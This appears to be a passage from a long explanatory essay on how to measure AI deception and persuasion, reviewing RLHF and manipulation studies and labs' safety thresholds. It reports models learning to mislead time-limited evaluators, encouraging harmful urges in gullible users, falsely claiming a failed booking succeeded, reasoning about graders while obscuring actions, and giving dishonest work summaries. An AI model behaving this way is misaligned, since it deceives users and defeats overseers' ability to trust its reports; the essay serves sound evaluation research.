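| Judge's d′ | Half the items are AI | 10% are AI | 1% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 96% | over 99% |
| 2 | 16% | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | 7% | 22% | 51% |

A d′ of 3 is close to the average for Russell's experienced readers. If only one article in a hundred were AI-made, even these readers would be right to accept about half the AI articles as human-written.

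The best cut-off also depends on the stakes. If missing an AI item is nine times as bad as a false accusation, the judge should divide the required likelihood ratio by nine. With 10% AI items, this returns the cut-off to the midpoint and the hit rate to 69%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, uses the same reasoning to define over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. By these definitions, the value of c alone is not enough to call a judge gullible or paranoid.

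Yan and colleagues' study of online teammates shows how misleading c can be. Participants had a c of 0.54, a definite lean towards "human". But about 44% of the teammates they judged were AI, and for someone who knew this and had a d′ of 0.12, the formula gives a c of about 2.2 as the best for making as few mistakes as possible. With that c, a judge would call fewer than 2% of the AI teammates "AI". The participants did so 32% of the time, so they were too suspicious if their aim was to minimise mistakes. Their likelihood-ratio cut-off, which Yan and colleagues report as a β of 1.065, would suit someone who expected 48% of teammates to be AI. Both descriptions of their lean are correct, because c gives the position of the cut-off and β gives the expectation that would justify it.

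People can adjust to a stated base rate, as the investigators did when they learned that half the confessions were false. *Represented but misread* tried the same with language models, telling them that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts were AI-made. The investigators' earlier tendency to believe confessions may have served them reasonably well at work if most confessions they hear are true. Whether it was right overall depends on how much harm the errors do, because an investigator who believes a false confession can send an innocent person to prison.

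Laboratory studies rarely reproduce the everyday base rate of lies. Of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo analysed, 343 saw equal numbers of truths and lies. Because people recognise truths better than lies, their overall accuracy of 54% depends on that proportion. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, they would score 60% if nine statements in ten were true and 49% if nine in ten were false. The change could be larger if people also adjusted their cut-offs to the new mix. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the data in light of this dependence on base rates.

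A threshold stated as a fooling rate has the same weakness. Suppose a regulator allows a chatbot to fool at most a third of its judges, and a company tests it on people with a d′ of 1 who know that half the conversations are with AI. The chatbot passes, with a fooling rate of 31%. If the company truthfully tells them that 80% of the conversations are with AI, and they adjust using the formula, the fooling rate falls to 3%, but they also call 81% of the humans "AI". If the chatbot is then released where only one conversation in ten is with AI, it would fool 96% of equally able users who adjusted in the same way.

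The fooling rate still matters. If the chatbot fools 96% of the people who talk to it, it deceives them, even if their cut-offs are sensible. But a tester can't predict that figure from a laboratory fooling rate without also measuring sensitivity and knowing how often users will meet AI and what they expect. As AI output becomes more common, people with a d′ of 1 should grow more suspicious even if their skill stays the same, and a smaller share of AI items should fool them. When the base rate rises from 10% to 50%, that share drops from 96% to 31%, but the number of successful deceptions per 1,000 items rises from about 96 to 154.

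## Judging whether a model's claims deceive

A user who knows that a chatbot is a machine can still form false beliefs from talking to it. Whether the chatbot deceived that user depends on what it claimed and how the user understood the claim, not on who wrote the text. The observer still matters because most definitions of deception refer to the person who receives the claim.

### Whose false belief?

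Traditionally, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, quotes a version that Ward and colleagues use for AI, in which the deceiver intentionally causes a false belief that it does not hold. To apply it, a tester has to find out what the AI system believes and intends, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Park and colleagues avoid this difficulty in *AI Deception* (2023) by defining deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than saying what is true. A regular pattern of behaviour is enough to meet this definition. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025) borrows from research on animal signals and looks for false beliefs that benefit the system.

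Some tests leave out the receiver. The MASK benchmark measures whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was honest 95.4% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's report about the model. But a model can pass such a test by stating a falsehood it believes, or by misleading people with carefully chosen truths. Tarsney's example of the latter is a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes, knowing that everyone will.

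Tarsney's own definition depends entirely on the receiver. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think.

Suppose a chatbot writes an advertisement saying that a car won a safety award, but leaves out that a rival won a more respected one. Two buyers would each put the chance that this is the safer car at 40% if they read everything available. The first buyer starts at 50%, and the advertisement moves her to 80%, so her distance from 40% grows from 10 points to 40. The second has heard a false rumour about the brakes and starts at 5%. The advertisement moves him to 30%, so his distance shrinks from 35 points to 10. Because the advertisement has deceived the first buyer but informed the second, a tester who wants a single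 verdict has to decide which buyers to consider.

Tarsney measures beliefs against the person's own considered view because he doesn't want AI systems to manage people's beliefs for their own good. If only the truth of the final belief mattered, a chatbot could hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to persuade people, correctly, that the vaccine is safe, and this wouldn't count as deception. But under Tarsney's standard, a chatbot also doesn't deceive when it confirms a false belief that the person would keep whatever the evidence. That seems too lenient when the facts are beyond dispute, and in those cases a tester can measure beliefs against the facts instead.

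### A listener who believes almost everything

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure of this kind, which they call belief misalignment. They describe the world as a list of facts, φ, each with the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). The listener gives each fact a probability, and the lists b⁰ and bⁿ hold those probabilities before the conversation and after the speaker's n messages. The measure is

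belief misalignment = (‖φ − bⁿ‖ − ‖φ − b⁰‖) / n

where ‖ ‖ means the sum of the absolute differences over all the facts. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth.

The score depends on how much the listener trusts the speaker. The paper's formal model uses a "naïve" listener, who assumes that anything the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. For example, a seller falsely tells a buyer that a house has a garage, and the buyer had put the chance at 50%. With ε = 0.05, a naïve buyer now puts it at 95%. The gap between the buyer's belief and the truth grows from 0.5 to 0.95, so the message scores 0.45. The score is 0 for a buyer who stays at 50% because he expects sellers to promise a garage whether or not there is one, and also for a buyer who has seen the floor plan. The naïve listener is therefore much closer to the most easily deceived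 user than to an average one.

Silence cannot deceive this listener, though, because the model changes a belief about a fact only when the speaker says something about it. A real buyer might well take a seller's silence about damp as a good sign.

Adding up the gaps for different facts can also hide a lie. Suppose the seller truthfully adds that the roof is new, which the buyer had also thought 50% likely. The roof gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 while the garage gap grows from 0.5 to 0.95, so the total stays at 1 and the score is 0. A tester who wants to catch the lie has to look at each fact separately.

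In the experiments, language models played both speaker and listener in four settings, including a house viewing and a charity appeal, and another model estimated the listener's beliefs. Twenty people then rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with how far the listener's beliefs moved towards or away from the truth, and 0.61 with the number of false statements counted by a judge model that knew the facts. With 60 dialogues, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 may well be due to chance. The results suggest that people consider the effect on the listener when they call something deceptive, but they don't show that the raters themselves would have been deceived.

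### Three minutes to check an answer

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In principle, a model can raise its score by giving more correct answers or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

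Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happened. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, recruited for their experience in reading and answering questions, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The team checked the evaluators' verdicts against those of people who had read the passages without a time limit, and the students' verdicts against an average of 34 tests per program.

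| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | All verdicts mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, and the evaluators worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions and slightly longer than before on the programs.

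The rise in false approvals could mean only that the evaluators had become readier to approve everything. The share of mistaken verdicts suggests that they also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Take the first row, and suppose that half of the model's answers were right. The evaluators then had a d′ of about 0.36 before the training. If only their lean had changed, their mistakes would have risen from 42.9% to about 44%. The actual figure of 58.5% is worse than guessing and implies a d′ of about −0.44. (This is a rough calculation, because the false-approval rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

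The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and its invented statistics and quotations were more convincing. Its faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. The reward had roughly encouraged this. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest.

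Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The language model received a passage cut so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from it. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design, but the team's paper doesn't mention it.

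Chandna and colleagues report on ICLR Blogposts that they repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators, so they haven't shown that people would find the corrected model's mistakes easier to spot. But the original figures probably overstate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

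The correction makes the choice of training observer look more important. A reward model can reward being right only if it has the passage. Otherwise, it can reward only persuasiveness. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained models directly on the correct answers, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

### Different answers for different users

The model in Wen's study had no information about individual evaluators, so it could learn only what works on people in general. A chatbot trained on its own users' ratings can also learn which users to treat differently.

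Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice. The 2% who rewarded encouragement had background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users and give the others sensible advice. It still learned this when the descriptions contained no hint of gullibility, as long as some other cue distinguished the two groups.

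An evaluator who averaged over users would probably miss this. The model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before the training. A small random sample of users could easily include none of the susceptible 2%.

All the users were simulated, and real ones may give fainter cues. But another of Williams's settings doesn't depend on unusual users. In it, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about a 2024 paper by Lang and colleagues, reports a proof that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when the people giving feedback see only part of what happens.

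Williams and colleagues then added a second observer, a language model that removed harmful-looking conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. It had learned to satisfy both observers with behaviour that was harder to detect than the lie.

### Before and after learning the facts

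*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later measured the effect on real people. In the study, 200 participants shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each had a requirement, such as an 8K television, and had to ask the chatbot about features that the product list didn't show. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

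Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. The other half used one trained on ratings that simulated customers gave after seeing how the purchase turned out.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the facts | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the facts | 2.65 | 3.71 |
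| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

True utility is −1 if the buyer chose a product that failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. Before they learned the facts, participants rated the two chatbots almost identically. A company relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second, even though the first left its users much worse off. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tests models from the same work and argues that RLHF systematically makes models more indifferent to the truth.

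### When the judge was also the trainer

An observer's sensitivity depends on the outputs as well as on the observer, so it can change when training changes the outputs. Suppose an evaluator rejects 70% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.37, but rejects only 10% of the wrong answers that contain an invented quotation. If training on this evaluator's approval leads the model to put an invented quotation in every wrong answer, d′ falls to about −0.44, even though the evaluator has not changed.

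If a model was trained to win an observer's approval, that observer is a poor judge of whether the model deceives, because approval can rise whether the model makes fewer mistakes or deceives the observer more often. Disapproval is more informative, because a model that can't win that approval even after training for it has clearly failed at something.

New people don't solve the problem if they have the same weaknesses as the training observer. Wen's evaluators had not supplied the reward used in training. But the models had learned to exploit a reward model or a pair of simple tests, and the same tactics also worked on the evaluators. A useful test observer needs information or methods that the training observer lacked.

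Developers who train a model to be honest face the same difficulty. Abdulhai and colleagues used belief misalignment as a training signal and report that it reduced deception by 77.6% compared with a standard instruction-tuned model. But they also used belief misalignment to measure the reduction, on new dialogues with the same kind of simulated listener. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to keep the score low with that kind of listener. A test with human listeners would help to show which.

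Liang's experiment is stronger in this respect. The second chatbot was trained on ratings given after the outcome, so its training partly explains its good ratings at that stage. True utility is less affected by this problem because the researchers calculated it from the products' features and prices, not from people's opinions.

Some evidence suggests that recent models take their graders into account. *Section 4a*, from the same notes on Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic occasionally found the model reasoning internally about how a grader would score its work, and sometimes trying to obscure what it had done. None of this appeared in its visible reasoning. The notes also report large reductions in important omissions and in misleading claims by the model about its own actions. Both findings could easily be true, but the model's attention to graders is a reason to ask which graders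 measured those reductions.

### Three judges of a claim

To measure what people come to believe and how satisfied they are, testers need users who don't know the facts. These users are much less useful as judges of whether they have been deceived, because a deceived person doesn't know it, and even people looking for lies detect them only slightly better than chance.

Uninformed judges can also misjudge honest models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model assessed another's solutions. It learned to classify them reasonably well when rewarded for matching the correct verdict, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing a language-model judge of that verdict, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or resistant to changing its answer. Failure to convince such a judge is therefore weak evidence that a model's claim is wrong.

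An expert with time and sources can establish that a claim is false, or that it is true but leaves out something important. Time alone makes a considerable difference. Wen's evaluators had the same passages as the people who set the correct answers, but with three minutes each, they got more than 40% of their verdicts wrong even before the model was trained with RLHF. Experts can also work on questions that have no answer key, which include most of what users ask. But experts are expensive and can be wrong, especially if their sources are misleading too. Finding a false claim also doesn't show that any user would believe it.

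Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions nearly turn the user into this second kind of judge. The tester would record what people believe before and after reading the AI's output, then give them the sources and time to reconsider. Tarsney estimates this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model, and thinks evaluators would have to automate much of it.

A judge who has the correct answer can count false statements quickly and consistently, and can calculate how far a listener's beliefs are from the facts. Such judges are available only where somebody knows the answer, as with Liang's product list or Wen's program tests. The count may also exaggerate the deception if the statements are so obviously false that nobody believes them.

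A model's claims about its own work suit this kind of judge unusually well, because a log can record what the model did. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that on one test Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Problems remained in everyday use, however. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the same document's account of 886 sessions inside Anthropic, in which Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A log can reveal such a guess even if it is right, because it shows that the model never checked.

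Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, in an automated assessment, similar to that of Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. The Astra report explains how its alignment tests relate to the model's training. Readers need this information to tell whether a higher score reflects better behaviour or a closer fit to the graders. Neither result measures how many users a false statement would have misled. To measure that, a tester needs users who form their beliefs without knowing the correct answer, and a separate judge who knows it.

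## Measuring persuasion against what the evidence warrants

Counting false statements misses true statements chosen to mislead, and it helps little with questions that have no agreed answer, so testers often measure how far people's beliefs move. But a good argument should also change a good reasoner's beliefs. If a smoker reads an accurate summary of the research on lung cancer and becomes much more worried, nobody has manipulated the smoker. A tester who measures only the change in belief can't distinguish this from successful propaganda.

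The tester also needs to know how much the message would have changed the beliefs of an ideal reader, who believes exactly as much as the evidence warrants.

### The Bayesian reader

Such a reader updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio works as it did for authorship, with "true" and "false" in place of "AI" and "human". Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a sleep supplement works. A trial of it would come out positive 80% of the time if the supplement works and 40% of the time if it doesn't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2. That result would double the reader's odds from 2:3 to 4:3, raising the belief to 57%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and would lower the belief to 18%.

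The reader should expect a positive result with a probability of 56%. The average belief after the trial is therefore

0.56 × 57% + 0.44 × 18% ≈ 40%

which is where the reader started. The same holds for any evidence, because a reader who expected the trial to raise her belief on balance would have reason to raise it already. A Bayesian reader's beliefs can move a long way, but she can't expect them to move in a particular direction.

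### Thirty guilty defendants, sixty convictions

A Bayesian reader can still be manipulated. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that someone who controls which evidence she gets can steer her decisions.

In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is more likely than innocence, and the example assumes that she also convicts if they are equally likely. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the result honestly.

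Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees this result, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so she convicts all 60.

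The judge reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She assigns a 50% chance of guilt to 60 defendants and 0% to the other 40, which averages to 30%, the true rate of guilt. Yet the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, for a total of 70, and she would have been right about the same number by acquitting everyone, because 70 are innocent.

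The prosecutor's power depends heavily on the judge's standard of proof, because people who act on weak evidence are easier to steer, even if they weigh it perfectly. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor's best investigation could mislead her about far fewer innocent people, and she would convict 33 defendants instead of 60.

A chatbot that decides which sources to look up is in a position rather like the prosecutor's, except that it can distort or conceal a result after seeing it, which Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the sender can't do. A Bayesian reader who knew this would trust the chatbot less and might treat its silence about a topic as a bad sign. A reader who didn't know this would be easier to mislead than the judge.

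The example shows why a tester shouldn't measure only what people do. Convictions rise from 0 to 60 in 100, while the average belief in guilt stays the same.

### Thirteen unexplained points

Real readers don't weigh evidence perfectly, and a tester can compare them with the Bayesian reader. Suppose someone starts at 40%, reads a chatbot's account of the positive supplement trial and ends at 70%. The trial doubles the odds, which warrants a rise to 57%. The remaining 13 percentage points are excess persuasion, the part of the change the evidence doesn't warrant.

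Percentage points are awkward for comparing people who start from different beliefs. Going from 40% to 70% multiplies the odds by 3.5, so this reader treated evidence worth a factor of 2 as if it were worth 3.5. Someone who made the same mistake starting from 90% would end at 96.9% instead of the warranted 94.7%, an excess of only 2 points, although both readers overrated the evidence equally. Comparing the factors, or their logarithms, avoids the problem.

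Excess persuasion can also be negative. A reader who moves only from 40% to 45%, for example, has given the trial too little weight. If half the readers end at 70% and half at 44%, the average is 57% and the excess appears to be zero. As with fooling rates, an average can hide a group that the chatbot misleads badly.

An excess also doesn't prove that the chatbot manipulated anyone. People may overrate the evidence in a fair summary because they don't understand how often such trials give false positives. The tester still has to find out whether the chatbot's wording caused the excess.

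### Who weighs the evidence?

All of this requires someone to supply the factor of 2. A statistician can calculate it for a clinical trial with known error rates. But for most claims a chatbot might make about immigration or nuclear power, someone has to estimate how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false, and experts with different politics will often disagree. Some disputes are also about values as well as facts, and evidence about a tax's effects can't determine how much a voter should care about fairness.

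The judge must also decide whether to consider only the evidence that the chatbot presented. Suppose there are six equally good studies of a supplement. Three double the odds that it works, and three halve them. A chatbot mentions only the favourable three. Taken at face value, they multiply the odds by eight and raise a reader's confidence that the supplement works from 40% to 84%. A judge who considers only those three studies will find no excess persuasion, but one who has read all six will conclude that the reader should still be at 40%, an excess of 44 points.

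The wider set of evidence seems the better standard for detecting manipulation, because selecting evidence is one of the easiest ways to mislead. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions use the same standard. But considering all the evidence gives the judge much more work and critics more to dispute. If a laboratory employs the judge, critics may reasonably suspect the judge of being generous to its model.

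Fact-checking isn't a substitute for comparing persuasion with what the evidence warrants. A fact-checker can confirm that a supplement contains magnesium, but that fact may not be evidence of whether the supplement works.

### Arguing for a side chosen at random

A tester can avoid rating the evidence by having the chatbot argue, in random order, for claims known to be true and claims known to be false. The tester then measures discernment, which is people's average belief in the true claims minus their average belief in the false ones.

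Suppose participants start out 55% confident in the true claims and 45% confident in the false ones. The table shows how they might respond to three chatbots that each argue for every claim.

| | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Average rise in belief | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any conversation | 55% | 45% | – | 10 points |
| After a chatbot that persuades equally either way | 70% | 60% | 15 points | 10 points |
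| After a chatbot that persuades better when it is right | 80% | 50% | 15 points | 30 points |
| After a chatbot that persuades better when it is wrong | 60% | 70% | 15 points | −10 points |

All three chatbots are equally persuasive, but only one leaves people better informed. The average rise, like bias in signal detection, measures how readily people agree with the chatbot. Discernment, like sensitivity, measures whether they agree with it more when it is right.

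A Bayesian reader provides the benchmark for both measures. If she knows that the claims the chatbot defends are chosen at random, and her starting beliefs are sound, her average belief across all the claims should not rise and her discernment should not fall. A 15-point rise in average belief therefore means that people are not allowing enough for the chatbot's being an advocate, even when their discernment improves. Testers can also check for a rise in average belief on questions without a known answer, if they assign the chatbot's side at random.

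Discernment can improve even when someone is being steered, as in the prosecutor's case. Before the investigation, the judge's belief in guilt was 30% for every defendant. Afterwards it averages 50% for guilty defendants and 21% for innocent ones, a gain of 29 points in discernment, yet the judge still reaches the wrong verdict as often as before. Measuring discernment works well for detecting a chatbot that makes people's beliefs worse, but less well for detecting one that informs them only as far as suits its purpose.

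### More facts, less accuracy

The largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive used political opinions, so it could not measure discernment directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues, then chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position. The persuasive effect was the difference in agreement afterwards between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

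The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. Chatting with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. When the researchers followed up a month after one experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Giving the models personal information added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a plain instruction to be persuasive. Developers' training choices also mattered. Two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power.

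A good reasoner should respond to facts, but the share of accurate claims was lower in many of the most persuasive conditions. The team used a language model, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 claims from the conversations. It rated 81% of them as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In another part of the study, a second model picked whichever of at least 12 possible replies it predicted would change the participant's opinion most. This made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive and their claims slightly less accurate, another case of a training observer that rewards being convincing.

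Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive methods.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on those who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

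Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition and six to seven in the most persuasive ones. Accurate claims also rise, from about 5 to about 16. Some of the extra persuasion may therefore have been warranted, but these figures can't show how much.

The study suggests that the false claims were mostly a by-product and not the main reason the conversations were persuasive. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were not detectably more persuasive. This would be expected if people gave false claims about as much weight as true ones, but it is also consistent with false claims having less influence. A Bayesian reader with access to the facts would have given the false claims no weight.

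The team tested the question more directly by telling Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information, which did not make it significantly more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even a conversation with 20 claims would contain only about half an extra inaccurate claim on average, so the test is weak evidence of how well fabrication persuades.

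Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might surpass elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this by comparing AI with random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. It found that AI outdid the experts. The typed format probably helped the AI, since nobody can type facts as fast as a language model. Beating a champion debater doesn't show that the persuasion was excessive, because a persuader with more good evidence should persuade more people.

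### Counting manipulative tactics

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines manipulation by how a model persuades people, which avoids having to rate the model's evidence. It counts persuasion as rational if it gives people facts and reasons they can scrutinise, and as manipulative if it bypasses their ability to reason. The researchers chose eight signs of manipulation, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and "othering and maligning", which means turning people against a group. They used a language model to check for these signs in the replies of Gemini 3 Pro, the model under test.

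The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. In one condition, the researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal of promoting one fund and explicitly told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that also favoured one fund. Afterwards, participants could stake part of a real bonus on their choice, although the researchers didn't invest it.

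In the public policy task, the team found the tactics in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when its instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet the two conditions were about equally effective at changing people's views on policy, and both were more effective than the cards. In finance, however, the explicit instructions made participants more likely to strengthen a view they already leaned towards, and in health the instructions made participants more likely to switch sides.

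Conversations in which Gemini appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end in agreement, while those in which it maligned others were more likely to. These correlations don't show that appealing to fear or guilt reduces agreement, because Gemini may have done so when a participant was already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it includes changes of mind that came from good arguments. In the finance task, though, much of the movement was arguably unwarranted. Both funds were fictional, and Gemini promoted whichever one its instructions named. A Bayesian reader who knew this would not have moved towards the promoted fund on average. The participants didn't know it, so they may have reasoned sensibly about a source they wrongly took to be impartial. If so, they were deceived more by the hidden goal than by any of the eight tactics.

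The choice of participants also mattered. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference in how often people changed their minds or acted. Most comparisons between the UK and the US did not. A laboratory that tested only British and American users could easily misjudge the effect on Indian users.

The comparison group also affected the results. In the health task, Gemini without the manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views. Those cards took the form of focus group reviews and were unusually effective, and participants found Gemini repetitive. A model can look harmless partly because the control material is so persuasive.

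### Whose beliefs count in the laboratories' thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and how they will respond if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four levels of persuasive ability. A model at the "low" level was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and one at "medium" matched typical human writing or a conversation with a typical person. A model at "high" was as effective as a "country-wide change agent", and one at "critical" could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI would release a model only if it was at "medium" or below with safeguards in place.

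Except for "critical", these levels specify which persuader to compare the model with, but not whom it has to persuade. A model might be as persuasive as a newspaper column to students, and far more persuasive than one to people who are lonely or confused. AI that beats champion debaters has clearly passed the comparison with a typical person. It is hard to say whether it has reached "high", because nobody knows how persuasive a country-wide change agent would be with a stranger in nine minutes of typing.

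The "critical" level does specify an audience, but sets the bar by the people who are hardest to persuade. A model that could talk one person in ten into handing over their savings would fall well short of "almost anyone", but could still ruin millions of people. Only the words "against their natural interest" separate harmful persuasion from good advice anywhere on the scale. At the other levels, a model that convinced people with excellent evidence would count as equally dangerous.

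OpenAI dropped the scale in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI moved persuasion outside the framework and said it would handle the risk by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models for this risk before release. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of topics for further research, and considered its inclusion a strength of the earlier version.

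Persuasion probably fits the last criterion worst, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. That is a fair reason to treat it differently from a biological weapon. But investigating misuse can't replace measuring beliefs, because an investigation that can uncover a propaganda campaign won't detect an ordinary chatbot shifting its users' beliefs further than its evidence justifies.

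Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The version in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The company describes the threshold as exploratory. It gives no figure for "substantially" and doesn't specify whose beliefs have to change, which matters a good deal because its own researchers found such different results in India. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the framework more generally for relying on the company's internal judgement.

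According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among four risks that providers must always assess. The code is more specific about the audience than either company, covering attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

| Threshold | Whose beliefs? | Compared with what? |
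|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023, medium | Not specified | Typical human writing or conversation |
| OpenAI 2023, high | Not specified | A country-wide change agent |
| OpenAI 2023, critical | Almost anyone | No comparison |
| Google DeepMind 2026 | Not specified, but in high-stakes contexts | A world without generative AI |
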